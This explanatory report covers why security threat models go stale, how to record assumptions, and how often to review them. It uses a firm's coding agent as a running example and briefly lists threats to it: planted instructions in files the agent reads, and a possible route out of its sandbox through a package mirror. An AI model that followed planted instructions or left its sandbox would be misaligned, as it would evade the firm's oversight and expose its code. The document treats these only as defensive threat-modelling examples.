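# Keeping threat models current: why security documents go out of date and what should prompt a review

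## What a threat model records and what a review checks

A threat model is a record of a system, what could go wrong with it, what its owners do about that, and the assumptions behind those judgements. Software teams usually write one while they design a product, then use it to decide which protections to build and which risks to accept. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) calls it the main engineering record of a design's security analysis. The paper also counts some documents with other names as threat models, such as bug bounty rules, which tell outside researchers what kinds of attack a firm will pay to hear about. Medical device makers that sell in the United States already give threat models to regulators as part of the approval process.

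After a threat model is written, the system, its suppliers and its attackers keep changing, but the document stays the same until somebody updates it.

### The four questions

Much of current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014:

- What are we working on? The team describes the system, often with a diagram.
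- What can go wrong? The team looks for threats to what it has described.
- What are we going to do about it? Each threat gets a response, which may be a decision to live with the risk.
- Did we do a good job? The team checks its own work.

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the framework's exact wording. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" draws a team into analysing the whole product, including finished parts, where changes take the most work and old arguments start up again. Focusing on current work is a sensible use of scarce time, but it means nobody is asking about the finished parts.

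The fourth question began as a fairly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found any threats and had fixed them. Shostack would now also ask it over a longer period, by checking whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports are turning up fewer or milder problems than before. A team that asks only at sign-off won't notice if the answer later gets worse.

The best-known statement in favour of returning to a threat model is the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Tufts University dates to 2020. Its fifteen authors, including Shostack, changed the fourth question to "Did we do a good enough job?" to suit organisations that are just starting. Shostack accepts that this helps them but thinks it takes attention away from the long view. The Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* still lists "continuous refinement over a single delivery" among its values, meaning that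 a single delivery has worth but continuous refinement has more. It also recommends early and frequent analysis that follows design changes in manageable pieces. It gives no review interval and no data, so these recommendations rest on the considered preference of experienced people.

### The parts of the document

A firm might use a coding agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. The agent reads the firm's repository (the shared store of its source code and the comments around it), writes changes, and proposes them for merging into the main version. The model runs on the machines of a single provider, an outside organisation that supplies the model, hosting, software or data a system depends on. The model's commands, such as those that test its changes, run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment inside the firm. The sandbox connects to one other machine,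 a package mirror, which holds copies of the open-source components the code needs. A small controller program outside the sandbox passes text between the model and everything else.

The threat model for this system starts with a diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, describes the usual kind, the data flow diagram. It has arrows for data in motion, symbols for stores and running programs, and rectangles for the people and outside services at the edges. For security work, it also has dotted lines marking trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts of the system that the owners trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the one around a virtual machine. Requests that cross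 a boundary often need a check on who is asking, and the data may need checking too. The firm's diagram has boundaries around the sandbox, between the firm and its provider, and between the agent's proposals and the main version of the code.

Next, a team lists the threats by asking which of the six kinds in the STRIDE checklist could happen at each element of the diagram. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out the checklist for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The six kinds are spoofing (using a false identity), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

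For the coding agent, tampering might mean that somebody plants instructions in a file and the agent follows them. Information disclosure might mean that the firm's code leaks from the provider. Microsoft warns that the checklist can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker, which it says includes challenging the design's assumptions.

Each threat then needs a response. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a Security Interest Group draft that the web standards consortium has not endorsed, sorts responses into four types: eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else, or accept it. Measures that reduce a threat, such as the human check on the agent's changes, are called mitigations.

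The last part lists the assumptions, which are statements the threat model relies on but does not enforce, such as "only employees can write to this repository". *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) defines the term similarly and adds that the statement may or may not be true. Separating assumptions from mitigations takes some care. A firewall rule is a mitigation, but it is an assumption that the rule covers every route out of the sandbox and is still switched on. Most mitigations depend on at least one assumption in this way.

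Guides differ on whether to write assumptions down. *Threat modeling in practice*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, includes a list of assumptions in the threat model so that people can check or challenge them later. W3C requires a description of the system and a discussion of threats and responses, but not a list of assumptions. The web page for *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) notes that assumptions help set the scope of an analysis but seldom get much attention.

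### Six assumptions about the coding agent

An assumption register lists each assumption with its evidence, its owner and the event that would make it false. The register below is for the coding agent and has an extra column for the decision that depends on each assumption.

| Assumption | Decision that rests on it | Evidence | Owner | Event that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only employees write what the agent reads | Nobody screens files or comments for planted instructions | Repository access list | Engineering | The firm lets customers post bug reports in the repository |
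| 2. The agent cannot reach the internet | The agent runs commands without asking first | Firewall rules and a connection test | Infrastructure | An engineer opens a route for a new tool |
| 3. The mirror only serves downloads | Nobody monitors traffic to the mirror | Mirror configuration | Infrastructure | An upgrade switches on uploads |
| 4. A person checks every merge | The agent may propose changes to any file | Repository settings | Engineering | A team turns on automatic merging for small changes |
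| 5. The provider keeps no code | The agent may read the firm's most sensitive code | Contract | Legal | The provider changes its terms, or the firm changes provider |
| 6. The model behaves as it did when tested | The firm does not repeat its safety tests | Results for one version of the model | Security | The provider updates the model |

A list shows more clearly than a paragraph of prose how the assumptions depend on each other and where the evidence falls short. The second assumption depends on the third because the mirror has to fetch its packages from somewhere. If the agent can make the mirror do more than hand over files, the sandbox may have a way out that no firewall rule covers. The evidence for the fourth assumption doesn't fully support it, because repository settings can show that a person pressed "approve" but not that they read the change.

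The fifth and sixth are largely outside the firm's control and could fail even if its staff changed nothing. W3C classes such problems as dependency threats, which arise from things a design relies on but does not control.

### What "stale" means

A threat model of any age is stale when an assumption behind a decision is no longer true and nobody has updated the document.

Much of the detail in Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper concerns products such as Windows NT and Internet Explorer, and is no longer useful for planning a defence. Its six threat categories, known as STRIDE, have lasted much better. When Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed practitioners for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), STRIDE was the method for finding threats that came up most often. Kohnfelder and Garg also noted that security software was typically built on the assumption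 that physical security was in place. This was becoming hard to guarantee in a connected world, so they wanted product reviews to address it explicitly.

A threat model can be wrong from the day it is written. Hernan and colleagues describe an invented sales-reporting system in which one data flow, from the analysis program to its database, sits entirely inside a trust boundary, so a strict theorist would skip it. They point out that the diagram only suggests that the program and database share a machine, and that the modeller may have assumed this wrongly or the team may not have decided yet. If the database is on a remote machine, the flow probably faces much the same threats as data arriving over the internet.

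A similar problem can arise with the coding agent. If it opens the instructions inside the packages it downloads, many of which strangers wrote, then the first assumption was never true, however carefully the firm controls its repository. The threat model is then mistaken rather than stale, because nothing has changed since it was written. The danger is the same, and checking the assumption against the system will still reveal it.

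A threat model is stale when a fact that a decision rests on is no longer true. If the infrastructure team changes its name, the register is out of date and somebody should fix it, but no protection depends on the name. If the mirror starts to accept uploads, the decision not to monitor it is no longer justified, and the threat model is stale even if every other line is accurate.

Nobody can tell whether a threat model is out of date just by reading it. A recent date on the cover may only show that somebody opened the file. A document untouched for years may still be up to date, but its owners can't know that until they check.

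### Re-reading, revising and redoing

"Review" can mean several amounts of work, and a firm that doesn't specify which one it wants will tend to get the cheapest.

Re-reading means checking whether each assumption is still true. For the coding agent, somebody tries to open an outside connection from the sandbox, looks up who can write to the repository and compares the provider's current terms with the contract on file. That person may find nothing to edit and just note what they checked and when. Microsoft advises validating assumptions and also considering what happens if they are wrong. A team can often judge from those consequences whether it needs to do more than re-read.

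Revising means correcting the text when the recorded details have changed but the reasoning still holds. For example, the mirror may have moved to a new server, or the contract may have a new renewal date.

Redoing a threat model means asking "What can go wrong?" again for some or all of the system. If the firm lets customers post bug reports where the agent can read them, crossing out "only employees" corrects the document, but outsiders can now put text in front of the agent, so the decision not to screen for planted instructions needs a fresh analysis. Hernan and colleagues observe that threats frequently appear only when people connect systems, because doing so tends to break an assumption that one of the systems relied on.

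Experts disagree about how much of the model to redo. OWASP advises against modelling an entire existing system at once, partly because the result would probably be out of date by the time the team finished. It recommends modelling new features as they arrive. OWASP acknowledges that this assumes attackers have already tried the older parts and the owners have fixed what those attacks revealed. Kohnfelder and Shostack give a reason to doubt that assumption. Severe and obvious weaknesses can go unnoticed for years because no attacker has looked for them, so they consider a clean record hardly any evidence of security. OWASP's advice seems right about the effort that analysis takes. For a system like the coding agent, though, it leaves a gap, because a change at the provider can invalidate an assumption about a feature that nobody at the firm has touched. Re-reading the whole register but redoing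 only the affected analysis would close most of that gap with modest effort.

### Four occasions for a review

The simplest way to prompt a review is to schedule it. A review cadence is the planned interval between reviews, and the right length depends mostly on how quickly the document's assumptions fail. Scheduled reviews don't depend on anyone noticing a change, so they help catch changes too gradual to stand out.

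The other occasions are event triggers. An event trigger is a named event that requires a review whatever the calendar says.

A change in the system is the easiest trigger to build into ordinary work, because the people making the change know about it. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) suggests that when a team designs and builds in one large proposed change, each such change should include a step to update the threat model before merging. W3C likewise asks for updates when a group adds or modifies functionality. Giving the agent a web browser or switching providers would be a change of this kind.

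A change outside the system is harder to catch, because the firm did not make it and may not hear of it. For example, the provider may update its model, or agents in general may become able to do something that the people who wrote the threat model thought they could not. Neither change alters the system diagram. W3C notes that the best threat models change along with the threats and people's understanding of them, but someone at the firm still has to watch for news of these changes.

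The remaining occasion for a review is an incident, at the firm or at another firm with a similar system. An incident can show directly that an assumption was false, if the people involved are willing to explain what they believed at the time. This is the reason for blameless post-incident reviews, in which reviewers ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time and no one is punished for honest error. If the agent's traffic turned up on the open internet, the reviewers would ask who had believed that the sandbox was closed and what evidence they had.

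## Theory: why assumptions expire and how often to check them

An assumption in a threat model can stop being true because the system, a provider, or attackers or their tools change, or because people's working habits drift from what the document describes. The type of change affects who learns of it and how soon, and therefore whether an event trigger can catch it.

### Four ways an assumption fails

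When a firm changes its own system, staff can often find the affected assumptions by searching, because many assumptions mention the part of the system they depend on. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) found that 65% of the assumptions they collected referred directly to an element of the data flow diagram. A team that replaces a database can search the threat model for that database and re-read the assumptions that mention it.

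Attackers can make an assumption false even if the firm changes nothing. A team might leave an attack out of its analysis because it would take months of skilled work, and then somebody publishes a tool that does it in an afternoon. A newly discovered vulnerability or a data leak can have the same effect, and the firm's own records won't show when this happened.

An outside company can make an assumption false without any technical change. One participant in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study assumed that all the outside companies had signed service agreements and would honor them. Such an agreement can lapse, or a company can pass the work to a subcontractor.

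Working practices drift without anyone planning it, and the change often has no clear date. Staff depart from the written procedure a little at a time, and each departure seems reasonable to the person making it.

### Practical drift

Safety researchers have studied this last problem for longer than security researchers have. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents. He described daily work as movement inside a space with three edges: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push staff away from the financial edge by asking for efficiency, and staff move away from the workload edge by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push work towards the safety edge.

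Rasmussen thought people almost never follow rules to the letter. The person who writes a rule usually has one task in mind, while the person following it has several to do at once and knows things about the situation that the writer couldn't foresee. Rasmussen pointed out that civil servants can strike by working according to the rules.

Backup protections make the drift harder to see. If a system has several layers of defence, skipping one has no immediate effect, so nobody gets a warning. One team's remaining safety margin may then depend on what other teams have stopped doing. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people dealt with truck loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save money in their own area, and none could see how their decisions combined.

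In *Friendly Fire*, Snook describes a similar process in the American military and calls it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case without finding a culprit. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, concluded that everyone involved had behaved much as theory would predict.

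The same process can affect any part of a threat model that relies on people doing something. For example, a rule may require a person to check every change a coding agent proposes. That rule can stay in force while the number of changes grows each month and the reviewers read less and less of each one.

Rasmussen and Snook both worked backwards from disasters. That method can show how drift led to an accident, but it reveals little about how often practice drifts harmlessly, or how fast it drifts. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the behaviour he described. This suggests that the theory is coherent, but it isn't evidence from a real workplace. Rasmussen's account also has no attacker. In a factory, a neglected safeguard causes harm when ordinary variation in the work happens to make it necessary, whereas in a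 computer system it may cause harm when an attacker finds it, which could be the same day or never.

Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to a wider margin until they have used it up, and a campaign works only while somebody keeps running it. He preferred to show people where the edge of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. For a threat model, this suggests telling the people who do the work which protections depend on them, rather than leaving that information in a security team's files.

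### What analysts assume

Van Landuyt and Joosen's study is useful because it looks at the assumptions people actually write down. They collected 96 STRIDE threat models of the same system, an online service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, post or online banking. Master's students wrote 91 and experienced practitioners wrote five. Everyone worked on paper from the same diagram, with a limit of two and a half hours. Together they recorded 640 assumptions.

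Most of the assumptions (59%) served to rule out a threat. For example, an analyst who assumes that the service keeps its encryption keys safe can skip every threat that starts with a stolen key. If that assumption later fails, the team has to reconsider all those threats. This may be hard, because only 30% of the assumptions stated their effect on the analysis. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the assumption and the threats it excludes, so that a team can trace the consequences if the assumption stops holding.

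About 17% of the assumptions concerned attackers or the trust placed in staff and outside parties, but only 7% did so explicitly. One participant wrote that employees had training in password management and therefore all had strong passwords. This is a claim about what attackers can guess as well as about employees. A later reader could easily confirm that the training still takes place without asking whether passwords have become easier to guess.

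The students had little experience, and 85% said specifying assumptions was difficult. The time limit may also have encouraged people to rule threats out, although the authors argue that similar limits apply in industry. Five experts are too few for a comparison, and everyone analysed the same system. The study looked at each threat model only once, so it gives no estimate of how quickly assumptions fail.

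### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

A large threat model may contain more assumptions than anyone can watch. Military planners had a similar problem, and RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called assumption-based planning to deal with it. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that the method grew out of US Army planning up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. Planners using the new method start from an existing plan and identify what must stay true for it to work.

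The planners first list the plan's assumptions and identify those whose failure would force a significant change. Dewar (2002), in a book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these load-bearing. The planners then ask which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event during the plan's period could make them false. They give most of their attention to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In a threat model, the load-bearing assumptions are those a decision depends on.

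The planners choose signposts for each vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption has failed or is in danger of failing. In Dewar's everyday example, the plan is dinner on a restaurant patio, and a signpost would be a forecast of rain that morning. The last column of the coding agent's assumption register serves much the same purpose.

Dewar and colleagues say that the main difficulty is finding signposts that are unambiguous and haven't been planted to mislead. Both conditions are hard to meet in security. Intruders have a strong incentive to keep logs looking normal, so normal-looking logs are weak evidence that a boundary still holds. Drift produces no obvious event, so its signpost usually has to be a threshold. For instance, a firm might review its approval process if the typical time spent checking a change falls below two minutes.

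The method also covers two kinds of action a firm can take before an assumption fails. Shaping actions make failure less likely, as when a firm negotiates a contract that requires its provider to give notice of changes. Hedging actions prepare for failure. For example, a firm might encrypt its files so that a provider that starts keeping copies can't read them. A firm can check a well-hedged assumption less often because less depends on it.

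Dewar warns that the assumptions behind a successful plan can become habit, until nobody thinks to question them. He suggests showing the planners' list of load-bearing assumptions to somebody new, with a note that these are all they could think of, because a fresh reader may spot one too obvious for the planners to have written down. In late 2000, users of the method pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that his plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. He agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

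There is little hard evidence that assumption-based planning prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's later book adds examples from the method's own developers and users. He expects the method to help most in uncertain times and to add little when the world is stable.

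### A formula for the review interval

Signposts show a firm what to watch, but it still has to decide how often to schedule reviews. Frequent reviews take up staff time, while infrequent ones leave the firm relying on a stale document for longer. A simple model shows how to balance the two, using illustrative figures rather than measurements.

Suppose that each assumption has a constant chance of failing in any given period and that the assumptions fail independently of each other. Adding up their yearly failure rates gives a combined rate, r. Six assumptions that each fail about once in twelve years give r = 0.5, or one failure every two years on average. The chance that all of them still hold after t years is

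exp(−rt)

With r = 0.5, this is 61% after one year and 37% after two.

Let c be the cost of a review and T the interval between reviews in years, so that reviews cost c/T a year. Let L be the loss the firm should expect from each year it spends relying on a stale threat model. On average, a failure happens about halfway between two reviews, which leaves the document stale for about T/2 years. With r failures a year, the expected loss is about rLT/2, as long as rT is small. In total:

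yearly cost ≈ c/T + rLT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when

T = √(2c / rL)

Suppose a review costs $2,000 and L is $32,000, which would fit a one-in-fifty chance each year of a $1.6 million incident. With r = 0.5, the best interval is six months. The firm then spends $4,000 a year on reviews and expects to lose another $4,000 a year to staleness.

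Now suppose the firm adds event triggers, which catch three quarters of failures immediately. The scheduled reviews only have to find the rest, so r falls to 0.125 and the best interval becomes a year. The formula then gives a yearly cost of $4,000 instead of $8,000. If each triggered review costs $2,000, these reviews add only about $750 a year, plus the cost of any false alarms.

If assumptions start to fail much faster, so that r rises to 2, the formula gives an interval of three months. By this point the approximation is rough. It counts two failures in the same interval as twice the staleness, although a document that is already stale can't become stale again. The exact calculation allows somewhat longer intervals:

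| Situation | r | Best interval by the formula | Exact best interval | Yearly cost by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triggers | 0.5 | 6 months | 6.6 months | $8,000 |
| Triggers catch three quarters of failures | 0.125 | 12 months | 12.5 months | $4,000 |
| Assumptions fail four times as fast | 2 | 3 months | 3.7 months | $16,000 |

Because the formula takes a square root, misjudging r by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. In the first example, reviewing once a year instead of every six months would raise the calculated yearly cost from $8,000 to $10,000. A rough estimate of r is therefore enough to choose between three months and two years, though probably not between five months and six.

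### Testing the model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assumption of independence as the weakest part of numerical models of the harm that advanced AI could do to society. Most of these models treat their inputs as independent, which the paper says is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that becomes good at writing malicious software will probably also become better at avoiding detection. Modelling these links is hard because their number grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten. Rasmussen reached a similar conclusion about accidents. Court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters persuaded him that pressure to save money had been wearing down several defences at the same time, so the disasters were not coincidences of independent failures.

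Correlation doesn't always change the best interval. Suppose the six assumptions always fail together, once in twelve years. Failures are then six times rarer, but each one leaves six assumptions false. If the loss is also six times as large, rL is unchanged and the formula still gives six months. However, if some of the assumptions support backups for others, the loss from a joint failure could be far more than six times as large, and the firm should review more often. When one assumption fails, the firm should also check those that depend on the same provider, people or estimate of attackers' skill.

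The failure rate is also hard to know. Even if r is 0.5, a firm has a 22% chance of seeing no failures in three years, so a clean record over that time is weak evidence that the rate is low. The firm may also have missed some failures, which would make its estimate too low. And r is unlikely to stay constant. Drift can make an assumption more likely to fail the longer people have relied on it, and an advance in attackers' tools can raise the rate for many firms at once. A firm can allow for this uncertainty by starting with a cautious interval, shortening it after a review that finds several failures, and lengthening it only after several reviews find none.

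The formula also treats every review as perfect. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching a false assumption, independent of earlier reviews, the document stays out of date for one extra interval on average. In the first example, the best interval drops to about three and a half months and the yearly cost rises to nearly $14,000. A review that never missed anything would be worth up to $6,000, three times the original price. Paying someone to test the assumptions properly may therefore be better value than having someone skim them more often. The case for thorough testing is stronger if the same reviewer overlooks the same assumption every time, because more reviews by that person won't catch it.

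Finally, the formula starts from a document in which every assumption is true. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 6.5% of the students' assumptions to be implausible from the start, and about a quarter of the students had made at least one. Some wrote, for example, that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although these reports showed who had received or read a document. Only one of the experts' 38 assumptions was implausible, but that is a very small sample. An early first review, ideally by somebody who did not write the threat model, would be the easiest way to find such mistakes.

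### Evidence, dates or both

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts did not reach a consensus on how often to update models of AI risk, but they generally agreed that a substantive change in the evidence should prompt an update and that fixed dates alone are not enough. Possible triggers included the release of a much more capable AI model, reports of a new kind of attack campaign, new results from capability tests and the failure of a core assumption.

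The paper argues against relying only on scheduled reviews, because the next one may come too late when conditions change quickly and can waste effort when little has changed. It proposes something like an assumption register that also records how confident the modellers are in each assumption, so that they can tell which ones new information has put in doubt. That information might come from incident databases, intelligence about attackers or logs of how people use AI models. Somebody needs access to these sources and the authority to act on what they find. Participants worried that the field lacked the resources to keep up.

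These are expert opinions, and the workshop participants mostly had in mind models that estimate the chance of catastrophic harm, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological attacks, rather than the threat model of one firm's software. The paper reports general agreement but no vote, and no experiment compared the two approaches. Still, the reasoning carries over well, since a firm that learns in March that its provider has changed its terms has no good reason to wait for a review in June.

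Scheduled reviews remain useful because a trigger works only if somebody notices the event, knows which assumption it affects and tells the right person. Drift may never produce an event. A threshold can help, but somebody has to take the measurement, usually on a schedule. Triggers also don't help with unwritten assumptions, because nobody knows to watch for their failure. A scheduled review gives a fresh reader a chance to find them.

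Scheduled reviews also show how well the triggers work. The claim that triggers catch three quarters of failures is a guess until the firm compares the failures its triggers caught with those found later. If scheduled reviews keep turning up changes that should have set off a trigger, the firm needs to fix its triggers and review more often until it has.

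## Interviews and surveys: how organisations maintain threat models

Security staff tend to agree that threat models need regular review, but interviews suggest that few organisations manage it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), which reports on ten interviews. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the work. A 2024 conference paper by Verreydt and colleagues draws on the same interviews, so the two publications count as one study.

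The researchers spoke to 13 people in dedicated security roles at seven organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. The organisations worked in energy, finance, shipping, transport and the public sector, and each had thousands of employees.

### Who goes back to a threat model

The people Verreydt and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling is a continuous job. But the researchers found that in practice it was mostly a one-time activity, and that teams infrequently revisited or updated their models. The researchers avoided percentages because the sample was so small, so the study doesn't show how often teams did this.

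When a threat model was revised, the development team often started the revision and asked the security team for feedback. In some organisations, security staff checked in with developers and prompted a reassessment if one seemed necessary. Both approaches depended on the developers' willingness and on the product owner, who decides what the team works on next. Some interviewees liked the idea of software that would prompt a reassessment when the code changed, but none of the organisations had it.

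Security teams were also short of time, and many still had a backlog of high-risk applications that were in use without a threat model. An afternoon spent re-reading one threat model delays the first analysis of another system, and that delay counts against the review in the formula from the previous section. A long interval between reviews may therefore be sensible for an organisation with a large backlog, even if it leaves some documents stale.

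Interviewees said that teams were starting to model threats earlier and more regularly, which made the sessions shorter and simpler.

### Old diagrams and unfinished work

A reviewer needs an accurate description of the system, but the Dutch security teams rarely received one. One interviewee said that "the documentation we get is almost never up-to-date". Sessions often began with people correcting the diagram, which one person in the same study called a bit of a waste of time. In large systems, each team knew its own part, but nobody understood the whole system.

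A firm can rely only so far on searching its threat model for whatever has just changed, because the search will miss any component that nobody drew. Correcting the diagram helps with this. Sion and colleagues report that when a security team brought a rough outline to a session, somebody would always point out a missing part that some of their own teammates did not know about.

Organisations also had trouble acting on the results. The team that owned the system was usually responsible for doing so, and security staff followed up only the most severe problems. Some teams treated the exercise as a formality and ignored the recommendations because their product owner had other priorities. A fix that needed help from an outside hosting company could involve a support ticket, long email exchanges and phone calls. Penetration testers, whom organisations employ to attack their systems and report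 weaknesses, tended to find the unresolved problems again later.

A threat model can mislead if it lists a protection that the team planned but never built, because a later reader may assume that the protection exists. One interviewee thought that inconsistent diagrams did less harm than assuming another team would handle a problem.

Another interviewee suggested comparing penetration test results with the threat model to look for missing threats and wrong assumptions. This seems a cheap way to start a review, since many of the organisations already paid for the tests. Two interviewees wanted incident responders to join the sessions because responders know which weaknesses attackers are using, but they rarely had time.

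### Having a process and using it

*Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani, 2021) is based on interviews about systems in which software controls machinery, such as vehicles or industrial plants. The interviewees were 11 security experts from nine organisations, including consultancies, software companies and vehicle firms. Eight of the 11 had some process for keeping threat models up to date. Yet according to the paper's abstract, a key challenge is that organisations often don't update the threat models of systems they have modified.

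The eight processes differed considerably. One expert did a thorough reassessment after a change, while another analysed only the new components and the existing ones they affected. A third used the source code's change history to find modifications and periodically discussed their effects with the system's architect. Two others mainly adjusted the priority of threats they had already listed, one of them using a questionnaire.

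Of the other three experts, one did not review threat models even when the systems changed. Another had no process because they were not involved in the businesses whose systems they analysed. The third said carmakers could not do continuous threat modelling correctly because they did not know about all the threats in the parts their suppliers provided.

Jamil and colleagues don't explain how their two findings fit together, but they are compatible. The first is the number of experts with a process, while the second is about how often systems change without an update to the threat model. Suppose that each of the 11 experts looks after a system with 100 relevant changes a year, and that the eight with a process update the threat model for 40% of them, while the other three make no updates. Most of the experts would have a process, but only 320 of the 1,100 changes, or 29%, would lead to an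 update.

Some processes may also update the document without making it accurate. Reprioritising an old list of threats, for example, does not add threats created by a change to the system. Some participants said they did continuous threat modelling only as a formality, so that their system could move to the next stage of development. Their teams may follow the process without ever checking the threat model's assumptions.

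It is hard to say which explanation matters most. The paper has no count of changes or updates, so its claim that organisations "often" fail to update is based on the impressions of 11 people.

### Updating for use and updating for compliance

A team may update a threat model for use, to check whether its decisions are still right, or for compliance, because somebody else requires an updated document. One review can serve both purposes, but they can lead people to do different work. If the firm with the coding agent switches providers, a compliance update might only change the provider's name on the diagram. A team updating for use would check whether the new provider keeps copies of the code, because the firm lets the agent read its most sensitive files on the basis that the provider keeps none.

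Most of the Dutch interviewees wanted developers to model threats because they found it useful rather than because they had to. Some organisations required a threat model for critical applications, but such requirements were otherwise rare. One interviewee said people lose enthusiasm when forced to do it. Another expected that, under compliance requirements, teams "will just not write stuff down anymore". That would be particularly bad for a list of assumptions, which is only useful if people admit what they are unsure about.

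The interviewees also cared more about the discussion than the document. They thought a threat modelling session taught developers to consider what could go wrong, and several said the exact method hardly mattered. A developer who fills in a form for an auditor may learn much less. But a good discussion with poor notes doesn't help the next person who has to work out which assumptions have failed.

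These views are plausible, but the study is weak evidence that motivation works better than rules. The interviewees were mostly advocates of threat modelling who worked in security, so their account of what motivates developers is second-hand. The study didn't compare compulsory reviews with voluntary ones, and it included no organisation that had tried threat modelling and given it up. Most importantly, these organisations already relied mainly on motivation, and they still rarely revisited their threat models.

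Motivation may help teams start a threat model more than it helps them maintain one. Interviewees said that teams cared about security but had too many other things to do. A manager could help by reserving time for reviews and letting the team decide how to run them. Verreydt and colleagues similarly recommend making threat modelling part of a team's normal work, provided it doesn't become a box-ticking exercise.

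A firm can get some idea of which kind of updating it has from what its reviews find. A single review that changes nothing is unremarkable. But at the failure rate in the previous section's example, there is only about an 8% chance that ten half-yearly reviews in a row would have nothing to find, so ten without a finding would suggest that the reviewers were not looking carefully.

### Surveys from companies that sell tools

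Larger surveys give percentages, but most come from companies with something to sell. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) covers 130 people in North America whose organisations had at least 500 developers. A consulting firm carried out the survey for Security Compass, which sells software that automates parts of threat modelling and also employed one of Jamil's co-authors.

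In that survey, 45% of respondents said their organisation typically modelled threats for every release, 18% said every year and 37% said only once per product. This suggests much more frequent revision than the Dutch interviews do. However, the respondents worked for large software developers and were describing their own organisations' habits. Only a third said their organisation had threat models for at least three quarters of its applications, so even organisations that model threats for every release may leave out a lot of their software.

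The automotive sector had the lowest rate, with 11% modelling threats for every release and 72% only once per product. Security Compass says that regulation drives security work in this sector, so the figures may offer weak support for the Dutch interviewees' doubts about compliance. However, the percentages could come from as few as 18 respondents, and cars have different release schedules from most software.

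The company's interest is clearest in its claim that automation "works". Its evidence is that 70% of respondents who manage security requirements with automated software also update them automatically, compared with 13% of those with manual in-house teams. This mostly shows that people with automated software use its automatic features, not that their requirements are more accurate.

ThreatModeler, another seller of threat modelling software, published a study in which 93.6% of respondents used automated platforms that their organisations had bought. The Dutch organisations used few tools beyond simple drawing software. Different samples could explain some of this gap, but the ThreatModeler figure is a poor guide to what a typical organisation does.

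A survey by Threat Modeling Connect, a community of practitioners, looks less like marketing, although a tool vendor also promotes it. More than 60 organisations contributed, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*. The summary in IriusRisk's *State of Threat Modeling Report* says that most respondents produced between 10 and 100 threat models a year. Of the respondents, 52% had no regular reporting to management, and only 25% had any kind of dashboard for their threat models. An organisation that adds dozens of threat models a year without tracking them will probably struggle to tell which ones need a review.

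### Whether updates prevent harm

None of these interviews or surveys measured whether updating a threat model prevented an attack. One Dutch interviewee called the value of threat modelling "an article of faith", because nobody can really measure security. Interviewees in the Dutch study said that an analysis done during the purchase of a system had later prevented a specific ransomware attack. This was an early analysis rather than an update, and the researchers had only the interviewees' account of it.

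Security Compass reports that threat modelling reduces risk by an average of 61.4%. Respondents reported this about their own organisations, and the figure covers threat modelling in general, not the effect of keeping models current. A convincing test of that effect would compare the harm to similar systems with and without regularly updated threat models. Serious incidents are rare, so researchers would need many systems or many years.

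### Newer studies and systems with AI agents

*An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) offers some evidence from interviews that teams often use threat modelling again when requirements change. Of the 26 interviewees, 17 agreed that practitioners widely use threat modelling. Participants who depended heavily on cloud providers took a narrower approach, checking only whether the provider's security features were sufficient.

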